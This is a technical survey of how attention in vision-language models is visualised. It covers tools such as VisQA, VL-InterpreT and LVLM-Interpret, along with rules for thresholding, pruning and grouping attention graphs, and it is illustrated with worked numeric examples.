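Attention graphs became common in tools for text models. Seq2Seq-Vis (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) and BertViz (Vig, 2019) draw bipartite connections between words. BertViz, as Li and colleagues describe it, places the tokens that gather information and the tokens they gather it from on two parallel axes and joins them with straight lines. Seq2Seq-Vis lets users hide the weakest connections. Attention Flows (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) extracts a graph from all the layers of a text model and arranges it in a circle, so users can follow attention layer by layer. According to *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025), this layout also makes it easier to compare two models.

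Another design labels the graph with words that the model's internal vectors point towards. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanation methods, describes VISIT, a tool by Katz and Belinkov that does this for GPT-2. The review highlights only three works specifically about how to present explanations, including VISIT. Of these, only VL-InterpreT was made for vision-language models.

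For current vision-language models, *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) builds one graph per layer with the image patches as nodes. An arrow runs from patch j to patch i if the attention between them passes a threshold. The paper analyses 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to questions from POPE, a test for hallucinated objects. For each one, the code marks all patches that overlap the bounding box of the object named in the question and measures how much of the graph runs through them.

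This graph shows how patches exchange information, which an overlay for a single word cannot do, but it contains no words. A decoder that receives the image before the question produces the same image-to-image attention for every question about a photo, so the graph stays the same and only the marked patches change. A difference between two questions would therefore reflect only where the objects are in the graph.

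### VisQA

VisQA (Jaunet et al., 2021) uses matrices because lines between many tokens cross and clutter the display. The main difficulty was the number of heads. The model, a small version of LXMERT, has nine layers for words alone, five for objects alone and five that connect the two. Each connecting layer has four attention steps, two between words and objects (one in each direction), each followed by a step within the words or within the objects. With four heads per step, this gives (9 + 5 + 5 × 4) × 4 = 136 attention maps.

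VisQA shows all 136 maps at once as small coloured squares. They are arranged from left to right in the order the model processes the data, between the photo and question at one end and bars for the five most probable answers at the other. Hovering over a square opens that head's matrix. The cells range from beige for a weight of 0 to brown for a weight of 1, and this scale is fixed, so a colour means the same weight in every head. When the user hovers over a cell, row or column, the tool draws the object's box and label on the photo, so the user can find "bowl 2".

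The user can also start from a cell and search for heads. If they click on the cell for the word "shorts" and the object "shorts", every head in which the attention weight between the two is below a threshold shrinks and fades. The user then doesn't have to open 136 matrices to find out where the model connects them.

The colour of a square depends on the k-number, which reduces a whole matrix to one value. For a single row, the k-number is the percentage of tokens needed to reach 90% of the row's weight, starting with the largest weight. For example, a row over ten tokens might have weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.12, with the other seven tokens sharing the remaining 0.08. The first two weights add up to 0.80 and the third brings the sum to 0.92, so three of the ten tokens are needed and k is 30. If one token had a weight of 0.91, k would be 10. If all ten had a weight of 0.10, nine would be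 needed and k would be 90.

VisQA sorts the k-numbers into four colour classes with upper limits of 12, 25, 50 and 99. Users can choose whether it summarises a matrix by the minimum, median or maximum k-number of its rows. If "knife" has a k-number of 10 in an eight-word question and the other seven words have 90, the minimum gives the matrix's square the most focused colour and the median gives it the least focused one. The minimum is therefore the better choice for finding a head that handles a single word.

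A low k-number shows that attention is concentrated, but not what it is concentrated on. A word that gives 0.91 of its attention to the right object has the same k-number as one that gives 0.91 to a sink token. The meaning of the classes also changes with the size of the input. A row in the most focused class needs at most four of 36 objects to reach 90% of its attention, but may need up to 69 of 576 patches, enough to cover several objects.

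For each head, VisQA also plots the k-numbers from about 1,500 image-question pairs. A head whose k-number is always high does little more than average its inputs. A head whose k-numbers form two peaks may be focused for one type of question and diffuse for the rest.

Two questions about the same photo can be compared by subtracting one question's matrix from the other's. Jaunet and colleagues asked "Is the train blue?" and then "Is the train red?" One attention head linked the box containing a blue train to the colour word in the first question but not in the second. This works only if the questions differ by just a word or two, because otherwise the rows and columns don't correspond.

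### The missing knife

The main example in VisQA is a photo with a knife near the bottom. The model answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence when asked "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The correct answer to similar questions is "no" in 67% of cases and "yes" in 33%, so learning the most common answer would not explain the mistake.

The boxes on the photo showed that the detector had not produced a suitable box or label for the knife, so the model had no token for it. Jaunet and colleagues then looked for heads that passed information from objects to the word "knife". One head linked the word to many objects, mostly fruit, and none of the others had a better match.

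They suspected that the detector was preventing the model from reasoning correctly, but could not confirm this from the display. They therefore trained a second model on objects that people had labelled. This "oracle" model correctly answered about 80% of questions with rare answers, compared with about 20% for the standard model. One of its heads linked the word "knife" to the knife in the image.

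The oracle has no practical use because it needs a person to label every photo. The researchers therefore trained a third model on the detector's imperfect objects, starting from the oracle's weights. This transfer model linked "knife" to two boxes labelled "handle", which covered parts of the knife, and correctly answered "no". Heads have no fixed order, so the same function may end up in a different head after training. To compare the three models, they searched all the heads in the layer for the best match.

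The display showed that the knife had no box, that the standard model connected the word with fruit, and that the transfer model connected it with handles. Training the oracle showed that imperfect detection lowers accuracy across the dataset as a whole. For this photo, a more direct test would have been to give the standard model a box for the knife and ask again.

It is also unclear whether the handles led the transfer model to answer "no". Deleting the two handle boxes would test this. The correct answer alone is weak evidence, because a model that didn't use the photo and always gave the more common answer would also have output "no".

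In another example, the photo showed pizzas but no knives, and the transfer model answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" It answered correctly when the two nouns were swapped. Filtering the heads by word showed strong attention to "both" but hardly any to "and". As a test, the researchers pruned 19 heads that focused on "both", which in VisQA means forcing them to spread their attention evenly. The model then answered "no" with the nouns in either order.

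They repeated this on the 34 questions in their evaluation set that contained "and". Accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, a gain of about five questions. They had used the display to choose which heads to change, and the pruning showed that those heads affected the answer. Pruning means something different in other tools. The tool by Li and colleagues sets a head's attention table to zero, so the head passes on nothing, and the two methods may give different results.

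### VL-InterpreT and the four blocks

VisualBERT and similar models put words and image tokens in one table. A single colour per head is then hard to interpret, since a head may be focused within the text and diffuse in the image. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits the table into its four blocks and gives each its own view. If the user picks a word, the tool draws one overlay on the photo and another on the text. If the user picks a patch, it shows the attention between that patch and both the words and the rest of the photo. An animation can show the photo overlay for each word of the sentence in turn.

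The overview is a matrix with layers along one axis and heads along the other, and the user chooses the statistic that sets the colour of each cell. This statistic has to be restricted to one block of the attention table. Each row of the full table sums to 1, so in a table of 100 tokens, the average weight is 0.01 in every head and the overview would have only one colour. The average over the word-to-image block varies because the amount of attention from words to the image differs between heads.

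Users can also add their own statistic. Aflalo and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how closely the overlay for a person matched that person's outline in the photo. In the model they studied, KD-VLP, the correlation averaged over heads was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle and later ones. Head 9 of layer 8 scored particularly high, and its overlay fitted the outline of a woman well. Users can use this overview to go straight to a few heads worth opening.

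In VL-InterpreT, as in VisQA, the label "vision-to-language" means that information passes from the image to a word. The tool's description, however, presents this block as the dependence of visual tokens on text tokens, which is the reverse. The queries and keys are therefore a more reliable guide to the display than the labels.

Two of the KD-VLP overlays accompany wrong answers. When asked about the colour of someone's attire, the model answered "white", and the overlay highlighted white feathers instead of the maroon dress. When asked about the olives in a stew, it answered "yellow", and the overlay highlighted a yellow vegetable. Both explanations are credible because the highlighted object matches the colour in the answer. Recolouring the feathers and asking again would show whether the answer depended on them.

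### LVLM-Interpret

*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) adapted these displays to models that write sentences, and demonstrated them on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The user uploads a photo, asks questions in a chat window and can edit the photo between questions. Selecting words in the response produces an overlay for any head and layer. Selecting patches shows how much each word of the response attended to them. This helps with checking a suspicious patch, because a patch that every word attends to is probably a sink.

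The tool also draws relevance maps with the method of Chefer and colleagues, and bars comparing the relevance of text and image. In one example, asking about a photo of a garbage truck in two ways exposed a contradiction. The model answered "yes, the door is open" to one phrasing and "yes, the door is closed" to the other. The bars showed higher relevance for the text than for the image. An overlay could not have shown this, since it covers only the image.

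In a second example, the model said that a man's shirt was yellow. When Stan and colleagues recoloured the shirt purple or green, the answer changed to match, and the bars showed more relevance for the image. These two examples are consistent with the bars, but are too few to establish that the bars predict how easily a rephrased question will mislead the model.

The third display is a graph whose lines show estimated relationships between tokens, not attention weights. For the word "yellow", the tool takes the 50 image tokens with the highest attention as nodes. An algorithm then uses the last layer's attention table to estimate which tokens remain related once the others are taken into account. The tool draws the result as a tree with "yellow" at the centre. Tokens one step away lie on the innermost ring and tokens two steps away on the next, and the user can widen the explanation ring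 by ring. Marks show links whose direction the algorithm could not determine and links that may come from a hidden common cause.

The method is meant to find a small set of tokens whose removal would change the answer. Because it works only from attention, its result is a prediction until someone hides those tokens and reruns the model. It also starts with the 50 most attended of 576 image tokens, so a patch that affects the answer but receives little attention cannot appear in the graph, and sink tokens may take up some of the 50 places.

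*LVLM-Interpret* averages attention in some of its views. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) presents another tool for LLaVA, which shows average attention next to a second overlay of the patches that most increase the log-probability of the answer. According to the tool's documentation, average attention may not show the real reason for a prediction. Users can first test the patches where the two overlays differ.

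### Displays for current models

VLM-Lens, a toolkit for extracting the internal vectors of many current models, does not directly support interpreting attention, according to *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025). The way it stores data also rules out methods that use gradients.

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for image classifiers without text input, shows the full attention matrix but keeps it small by cutting the photo into a 3 × 3 grid of patches. With the classification token, this gives a 10 × 10 matrix in which users can inspect every weight. The usual 14 × 14 grid would give a 197 × 197 matrix, whose 38,809 cells are too many to read individually in a browser. With the coarser grid, the model may recognise a dog but mistake its breed, and its attention may differ from that of a model with smaller patches.

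For large models, researchers more often draw a matrix of heads. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) shows the 32 layers and 32 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B as 1,024 cells. Each cell's colour shows the average attention to image tokens, and a number in the cell gives the average attention to the instruction and the text prompt. The design descends from VisQA's squares, but the k-number there measures how concentrated the attention is, while the colour here measures how much of it goes to the image.

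Neither statistic shows whether a head matters for the answer. Experts who tried VisQA suggested varying the size of the squares to show each head's influence. *Counting Circuits* (2026) does something similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with three side-by-side matrices showing the effect of removing each head, its attention to the image and its attention to the text. Some heads that were important for counting gave the image relatively little attention, although their output pointed towards the correct number. Others gave it more than half of their attention but did not encode a number. Colouring heads by image attention alone would make the heads that did not encode a number more prominent than those that pointed towards the correct one.

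*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that removing heads one by one is not enough to identify those that carry image information to the text, because a model may use several heads for the same purpose. A pale cell in the first of the three matrices could therefore belong to a head that does carry image information, if other heads compensated for its removal.

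A matrix can also stay small if its rows and columns represent regions. *Gaze Heads* draws the table behind each head's gaze score as a 6 × 6 matrix of comic panels, with one row for each panel asked about. In the best gaze heads, only the diagonal is bright, a pattern readers recognise immediately. Six overlays per head would contain the same information, but readers would have to compare them one by one.

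When the model describes the whole strip without being asked about any panel, the rows are the words of its response. The bright cells form a staircase because attention moves to the next panel within a few words of the description moving there. For ordinary photos, the same project uses overlays, averaging the gaze heads' attention over all the words that describe one object.

Its online demonstration lets the user change attention as well as look at it. Qwen3-VL-2B runs in the browser and describes a strip of six panels. When the user moves the mouse over a panel, the software redirects ten attention heads to that panel, and the model begins to describe it. The colour of each word shows which panel was selected at the time, so the user can see whether the text followed the attention. On ordinary photos, this control is weaker for small objects, whose boxes contain few image tokens.

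## Hiding weak connections as objects and tokens multiply

The number of lines in a bipartite graph or cells in a matrix grows with the number of image tokens. The table gives these counts for a 20-word question and one attention head, along with the width available to each matrix column on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

| Image tokens | Lines or cells | Width of a matrix column |
|---|---|---|
| 36 objects | 720 | 53 pixels |
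| 576 patches | 11,520 | 3.3 pixels |
| 4,000 patches | 80,000 | half a pixel |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so attention from 20 words to 576 image patches produces about 11.8 million weights. Text models had a milder form of this problem. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), the paper on BertViz, reports 384 attention patterns per input for BERT-Large.

Jaunet and colleagues chose matrices for VisQA partly because they knew the input size in advance, with at most 36 objects and short questions. For larger inputs, they suggest that a bipartite graph might save space if it hides elements below an attention threshold. They regard this as a trade-off, because a reader may need every box to judge an answer. In the missing knife example, hiding some boxes would have made a knife that received little attention look the same as a knife with no token.

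In another VisQA example, a woman is holding a hair dryer. The detector produced no box for it, and the model answered "remote-control". In most of the heads that pass information from objects to words, the strongest link connected "holding" with boxes labelled "hands". But some heads also linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob", and pruning those heads changed the answer to "cell phone". A graph with only the strongest link per head would usually have shown the hands and hidden the television, which is the more plausible source of "remote-control".

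### What a fixed cut-off keeps

The simplest rule hides every weight below a fixed value t. Since a word's weights sum to 1, this limits the number of lines. If N weights are each at least t, their sum is at least N · t, so

N · t ≤ 1, and therefore N ≤ 1/t

Each word's attention weights sum to 1, so a cut-off of 0.05 leaves it with at most 20 lines, whether the photo has 36 image tokens or 11,750. Twenty words have at most 400 lines. The limit also holds for weights averaged over heads, which still sum to 1, but not for gradient-weighted relevance, which has no fixed total.

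In a model where words and patches share one softmax, fewer patches can reach the cut-off. If a word gives the image 0.12 of its attention, at most two patches can reach 0.05. If the software renormalises the image weights before applying the cut-off, up to 20 patches can reach it, but a renormalised weight of 0.05 corresponds to an original weight of only 0.006.

The limit applies to how many lines can start at each word, not how many can end at each patch. A sink token can receive a line from every word, so most lines in a thresholded graph may end at a few sinks.

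A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as the number of tokens grows. If a word spread its attention evenly over n image tokens, each would get a weight of 1/n, which is 0.028 for 36 objects and 0.0017 for 576 patches. With a cut-off of 0.05, an object with twice the uniform weight is shown (0.056), but a patch with twice the uniform weight is hidden (0.0035). A patch would need 29 times the uniform weight to appear, or 200 times in a photo with 4,000 patches. The graph therefore leaves out attention spread over a large object but still shows a sink, because the sink's weight is in a single token.

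### Four rules applied to one word

Common alternatives to a fixed cut-off are to keep the k largest weights, the smallest set of tokens that together reach a given share of the total attention, or every weight above a multiple of the uniform value.

Suppose the word "banana" gives 0.50 of its image attention to the banana, 0.20 to a sink token on the wall, and 0.30 to everything else in equal parts. In an object model with 36 tokens, the banana is one token and gets the whole 0.50. In a patch model with 576 tokens, it covers 50 patches, which get 0.01 each. The rules then draw these lines:

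| Rule | 36 objects: lines | Mass hidden | 576 patches: lines | Mass hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of at least 0.05 | 2 | 30% | 1 | 80% |
| Ten largest weights | 10 | 23% | 10 | 71% |
| Smallest set with 90% of the mass | 25 | 10% | 401 | 10% |
| At least twice the uniform value | 2 | 30% | 51 | 30% |

With patches, the fixed cut-off leaves one line, from "banana" to the wall. The ten largest weights include the wall and nine of the banana's 50 patches. If the banana's patches differ slightly in weight, those differences decide which nine appear, and the reader sees scattered dots instead of a fruit. The 90% rule adds 350 background patches to reach its target. Only the threshold set at a multiple of the uniform value selects the whole banana without the background, although it also keeps the sink.

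The rules differ in what they guarantee for a word with n image tokens:

| Rule | Number of lines | Mass shown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of at least t | at most 1/t | no minimum |
| k largest weights | k | at least k/n |
| Smallest set with share p | up to about p · n | at least p |
| At least c times the uniform value | at most n/c | no minimum |

The rules differ most clearly for a word that attends to all patches equally. With 576 patches, the 90% rule draws 519 lines. The rule for the ten largest weights picks ten patches arbitrarily and hides 98% of the attention mass, so the word appears to favour those ten patches. The fixed cut-off and the multiple of the uniform value both draw nothing. An empty result from the multiple means that no patch stood out, but one from the fixed cut-off could also come from a word whose attention was concentrated on a large object.

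A cut-off set as a multiple of the uniform value also gives consistent results at different resolutions. If a finer grid splits each patch into four and divides its weight equally, both the weight per patch and the uniform value fall to a quarter, so the same area of the photo stays visible but with four times as many lines. In a photo with 4,000 patches, the banana would cover about 350 of them. An overlay would still be easy to read, but there would be too many lines to read unless the software summed the weights of each object's patches before applying the cut-off.

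Keeping a fixed share of the mass is better when the reader must know how much is missing, and keeping a fixed number of lines is better when space is the main constraint. Whatever the rule, the caption should give the rule and its value, the number of lines shown and possible, the mass hidden for each word, and whether the weights were renormalised to the image. The hidden mass should not just be averaged over words, because the same rule may hide 10% of it for a noun and 90% for "the". For the last row of the patch example, the caption could read: "Patches with at least twice the uniform weight: 51 of 576. Hidden: 30% of the image attention. The image received 12% of all attention."

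The hidden mass still does not measure how much evidence is missing, because a small omission can do more damage than a much larger one. Work on speeding up models by removing image tokens gives some indication of this. *Bifocal* (2026) starts with 576 image tokens and compares the effects of removing equal numbers chosen by their relation to the text, from the image alone, or at random. The model must draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. When few tokens are removed, random removal hardly affects accuracy, while removing text-related tokens lowers it sharply. As the removals approach half of all tokens, the difference between removing text-related tokens and removing those chosen from the image alone largely disappears.

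A cut-off at a single layer can also hide informative tokens. *Capturing Token Tendencies for Training-Free Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens often discards them. Its method sorts tokens by whether their importance rises, fluctuates or falls, and restores undervalued tokens whose importance is rising. This gave better results than a fixed top-k selection, particularly on visual reasoning. The tests measured the model's accuracy after pruning, not what readers learn from a display, but they give a reason to check a patch against the cut-off in more than one layer before treating it as unimportant.

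### The graph at every cut-off

A developer can show how the graph changes as the threshold moves instead of defending a single threshold. Text tools such as *Dodrio* (2021) already offer an interactive version, drawing attention as a graph with an adjustable threshold. The systematic version is called a filtration, which is the series of graphs for each threshold, in order.

The earlier prompt "Mug behind the banana?" had four words and five objects, or nine nodes. With a cut-off above 0.70, there are no lines and every node is a group of its own. Lowering the cut-off adds lines and merges groups:

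| Cut-off | Lines | Separate groups | What joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 8 | "mug" and the mug |
| 0.60 | 2 | 7 | "banana" and the banana |
| 0.35 | 4 | 5 | "behind" with both pairs |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4 | the bowl |
| 0.20 | 10 | 1 | "the", the spoon and the table |

The previous section drew the graph with four lines using a cut-off of 0.30, but any cut-off from 0.35 down to just above 0.25 gives the same graph. At 0.20, the word "the" connects the whole graph, although it did not single out any object. A connected graph can therefore result from a single word with even attention.

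Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used filtrations to study text models. They treat each link as undirected, take the larger of the two attention weights between a pair of tokens, and convert it to a distance:

d(i, j) = 1 − max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

Strong links have short distances, so they appear first. A group is "born" when it appears and "dies" when it merges with another. Drawing each lifetime as a horizontal bar gives a barcode, with one bar fewer than there are tokens. For the nine nodes above, the eight merges happen at weights of 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so the bars have an average length of 0.64. The barcode also records closed loops, which can appear when a new line connects two nodes already in the same group.

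For the sentence "There is snowing today.", one head in BERT's first layer mostly linked each token to the next, forming a chain at a cut-off of 0.1. A head in layer 9 linked the tokens to the end-of-sentence marker, forming a star at 0.5. To test whether such structure is informative, Cherniavskii and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge whether English sentences were acceptable. They measured its agreement with the correct labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With BERT's weights unchanged, adding measures from the attention graphs raised the score on test sentences from 0.08 to 0.42. When they first trained BERT on the task, the measures raised the score only from 0.54 to 0.57.

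Their method can also compare two inputs without a cut-off. In the sentences "Cheryl had trained Tara" and "Cheryl had murmured Tara", the link between the verb's group and the rest had a weight of 0.35 with "trained" and 0.53 with "murmured". This link adds 0.18 to the total difference between the two graphs, which is the sum over all such links. The same calculation would suit pairs of questions with matching tokens, such as "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?"

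These results come from short sentences. With 20 words and 576 patches, the barcode would have 595 bars, most of them ending at very small weights. A simpler plot works better for a patch model. It shows the number of lines and the hidden mass at each cut-off, with the cut-off in multiples of the uniform value and the chosen setting marked. Readers can then see whether the graph is stable around that setting, but a stable pattern of attention can still have no effect on the answer.

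### Pruning by contribution

A rule based on attention weights keeps a sink with a large weight even if its value vector is almost empty. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, rank links by what they add to the receiving token. Their graph has a node for each token after each attention and feed-forward block. A token's new vector y is the sum of the vectors z₁, z₂ and so on that arrive through its links, including its own old vector. The importance of a link depends on how close its vector is to the sum:

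proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in y. Suppose the old vector is (2, 1). A sink with an attention weight of 0.60 and a value of (0.5, 0) adds (0.3, 0). A banana patch with a weight of 0.10 and a value of (7, 10) adds (0.7, 1). If the other tokens add nothing, the new vector is (3, 2), and the importances are 0.60 for the old vector, 0.06 for the sink and 0.34 for the patch. The sink has six times the patch's attention weight but less than a fifth of its importance.

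The software starts at the last token's final vector, keeps every incoming link above a threshold τ, and repeats this for each node it reaches until it arrives at the input. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04. The importances of a node's incoming links sum to 1, so the 1/t limit applies here too, and each node keeps at most 25 links at a threshold of 0.04. The limit applies to each node separately, so the graph can still branch at every layer.

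On a task where GPT-2 Small predicts the right name in a sentence, the method found heads that researchers had already identified by patching, which replaces a model's internal values and measures the effect on the output. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes. The graph also included heads that were active for almost any sentence. These disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting sentence. For a photo, a similar comparison could separate links that depend on the question from links that are always present.

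Ranking by contribution can still hide evidence that is spread across many patches. Fifty patches that each supply 0.01 of a node's vector together supply half of it, yet a threshold of 0.04 removes them all. This can also happen across heads, because the method removes weak links in each head before adding the heads up. If 32 heads each bring 0.005 from the same patch, the total is 0.16, but a threshold of 0.01 removes every link. Ferrando and Voita saw no significant effect from this order of steps in their experiments, which covered only text models. The formula also assigns zero to a vector that points away from the sum, so evidence against the result may be missing.

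Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, keep a fixed number of links instead of setting a threshold. Their method, s-Trace, starts at the last token and repeatedly adds the most important link connected to the graph so far, until it reaches that number. This makes it a top-k rule for the whole network. For 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, they count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 links. They then run the model with only the selected links and compare its predictions with the original ones.

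In ten text models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, keeping about a thousandth of the links was enough to recover the most likely next token. Keeping a hundredth reproduced 40% to 60% of the probability distribution, and going beyond 60% required about ten times as many links. In the 100-token example, a thousandth is still about 5,000 links, too many to read one by one. With 576 image tokens and 40 text tokens, the full graph would have about 190 million links, and a thousandth of them would be about 190,000. Kervadec and colleagues did not test whether that fraction is enough for images.

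### Pruning by influence on the answer

A link can supply most of a node's input and still hardly affect the answer, because the node may not matter. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore prune by influence on the final output. Their attribution graphs describe a substitute model in which a transcoder, a network with only a few units active at a time, approximates the original model's feed-forward blocks. The transcoder's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as being inside an acronym. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens and the approximation errors.

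To prune the graph, the code takes the absolute value of every link and scales each node's incoming links to sum to 1. It then adds up each node's influence on the possible next tokens over paths of every length, using the same path sum as VTRACE, and weights that influence by those tokens' probabilities. The code keeps the most influential nodes until they hold about 80% of the total influence. It scores each remaining link by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring links until they hold about 98% of the total score. For example, a link that supplies 0.10 of the input to a node with an influence of 0.50 scores 0.05, so it ranks above a link that supplies 0.90 of the input to a node with an influence of 0.02, which scores 0.018.

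This pruning applies the share-of-mass rule to influence instead of attention. It typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of links by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues publish the result at four settings for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
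|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, and pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by another 0.12 while removing far fewer nodes. A table like this lets readers judge the chosen setting, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Even after pruning, many of their graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so they also group related features by hand.

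When the researchers switched off features one at a time, the influence scores predicted the effects on other features reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. However, the graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they do not explain why one token attends to another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature near option B, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. In a vision-language model, such a graph could show that a patch contributed to "yellow" without explaining why the word "banana" attended to that patch.

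In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, which reduces 4,096 patches to 256 image tokens. With 48 active features per token in each of 34 layers, the image tokens alone can produce about 418,000 feature nodes. The code drops links whose absolute value is below a small constant, and experts then group the remaining features by hand. Because the links do not sum to 1, the constant does not limit the number of links or the influence that the graph hides. Features on image tokens are hard to name, so the experts consult attention-rollout maps from the vision encoder. Yang and colleagues tested their circuits by changing features and observing the output.

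Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, studied the same model and ranked the patches by their contribution to a word. In their examples, blanking out the ten highest-ranked patches lowered the word's probability. They then paired photos with questions that can be answered without the photo, such as "What is 20 + 30?" A top-k rule always selects some patches, and it did so here, but blanking them out changed almost nothing. The graph had very few connections between the image and the answer. Without this check, a map of the top ten patches could have suggested that the model used the photo for the sum.

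Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the graph reveals hallucinations, using 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers. Paths covered an average distance of 64.5 tokens in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones. The strongest feature held 5.3% of the total activation in hallucinated answers and 5.0% in correct ones. A classifier that combined five such measures scored 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Differences this small would be invisible in a drawing of the graph, even a carefully pruned one.

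## Grouping tokens, regions and heads

Grouping shortens an attention display by adding weights together, rather than leaving out those below a cut-off. Fifty patches of a banana that each fall below the cut-off can therefore still appear as one strong line. For models that use patches, Jaunet and colleagues suggested dividing the photo into regions. Most other parts of an attention display can also be grouped into larger units.

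| Items | Possible groups | Ways to find the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | words | the tokenizer's word boundaries |
| Patches | blocks, segments, objects | fixed grid, segmentation, detected boxes, clustering |
| Heads | heads that behave alike | clustering, fixed rules |
| Layers | early, middle and late bands | equal bands, breaks in the curve of the image's share |
| Generated words | phrases, sentences, reasoning steps | punctuation, a language model that labels the steps |

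In a table of attention weights, the two sides of a link need different treatment. The code should average over the tokens that gather information and add up the tokens they gather it from. For a gathering group G and a receiving group H,

W(G, H) = (1 / |G|) Σ αᵢⱼ over all i in G and j in H

Suppose the two pieces of "strawberry" give the fruit 0.30 and 0.50 of their attention. The whole word then gives it their average, 0.40, and each row of the grouped table still sums to 1. Adding the two values would give 0.80 and inflate the attention from words with more pieces.

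### Finding regions in a photo

A fixed grid is the simplest choice. Blocks of 4 × 4 patches turn a 24 × 24 grid into 36 blocks, so a matrix for 20 words shrinks from 11,520 cells to 720. A matrix for 36 detected objects would be the same size, but the blocks don't follow the edges of objects.

Object models needed grouping too, because a detector often draws several boxes around the same thing. For VisualBERT, Li and colleagues grouped the boxes by hand. They matched each box drawn by annotators to the closest detected one, sorted the detected boxes into categories and added up each word's attention within a category. In one photo, the woman received significant weight from both "husband" and "woman" at first, but higher layers connected each word with the right person. The drawings also use an asterisk to show boxes that received a lot of attention but that no annotator had marked. Without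 these boxes, the drawings would not show attention to anything the annotators had skipped. The drawings show the model at its best, because they use the heads that were most accurate at matching words with objects.

Segmentation software can replace grouping by hand. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), a study of hallucinated objects, uses a network called Mask2Former to give every pixel a class such as "dog" or "grass". Each image token takes the class that covers most of its area, and the code sums the attention within each class. It then computes the entropy of these sums to measure how widely a word's attention spreads across classes. If a word attends equally to 50 banana patches, the entropy over patches is log 50, or about 3.9. The entropy over classes is 0, so it no longer rises just because an object is large. However, two bananas also become one class, so a display built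 this way cannot show which of them the word attended to. Thin objects may also drop out. A spoon handle 10 pixels wide covers less than half of any 32 × 32 token, so the token usually takes the class of the table behind it.

Superpixels are a finer option. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines them as groups of pixels with similar colours and edges, smaller than semantic segments. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four superpixel algorithms with LIME, a method that explains an image classifier through its superpixels. The parts that LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. Compact-Watershed agreed best with the areas people had marked, and Quick-Shift, LIME's usual algorithm, agreed least. In a broader comparison of methods that hide parts of a photo, *Segmentation and Smoothing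 Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) finds that the formula for the scores matters noticeably less than the segmentation. *XRAI* (2019) cuts the photo into more segments than it needs so that the result does not depend on one setting. These results are all for image classifiers, but nothing about them suggests that attention maps would be less sensitive to the choice of segmentation.

### Sum, mean and area-adjusted score

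Once the regions are fixed, the code needs one number for each. Suppose a word's attention to 576 patches, renormalised to the image, falls on two regions and a remainder:

| | Patches | Sum | Mean per patch | Sum divided by share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 100 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 2.3 |
| Region B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 14.4 |
| Everything else | 472 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

A scores higher than B on the sum but lower on the other two scores. The sum measures how much of the word's image attention went to a region, which is what the width of a line in a graph should show. The mean measures how strongly the word attended to a typical patch in the region, which is roughly what a reader sees as brightness on an overlay. The last column gives the region's attention as a multiple of what it would have received if attention were spread evenly.

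Within one photo, the mean and the area-adjusted score rank regions in the same order, because the area-adjusted score is 576 times the mean. Comparing photos or models requires the area-adjusted score, because the mean falls as the number of patches grows.

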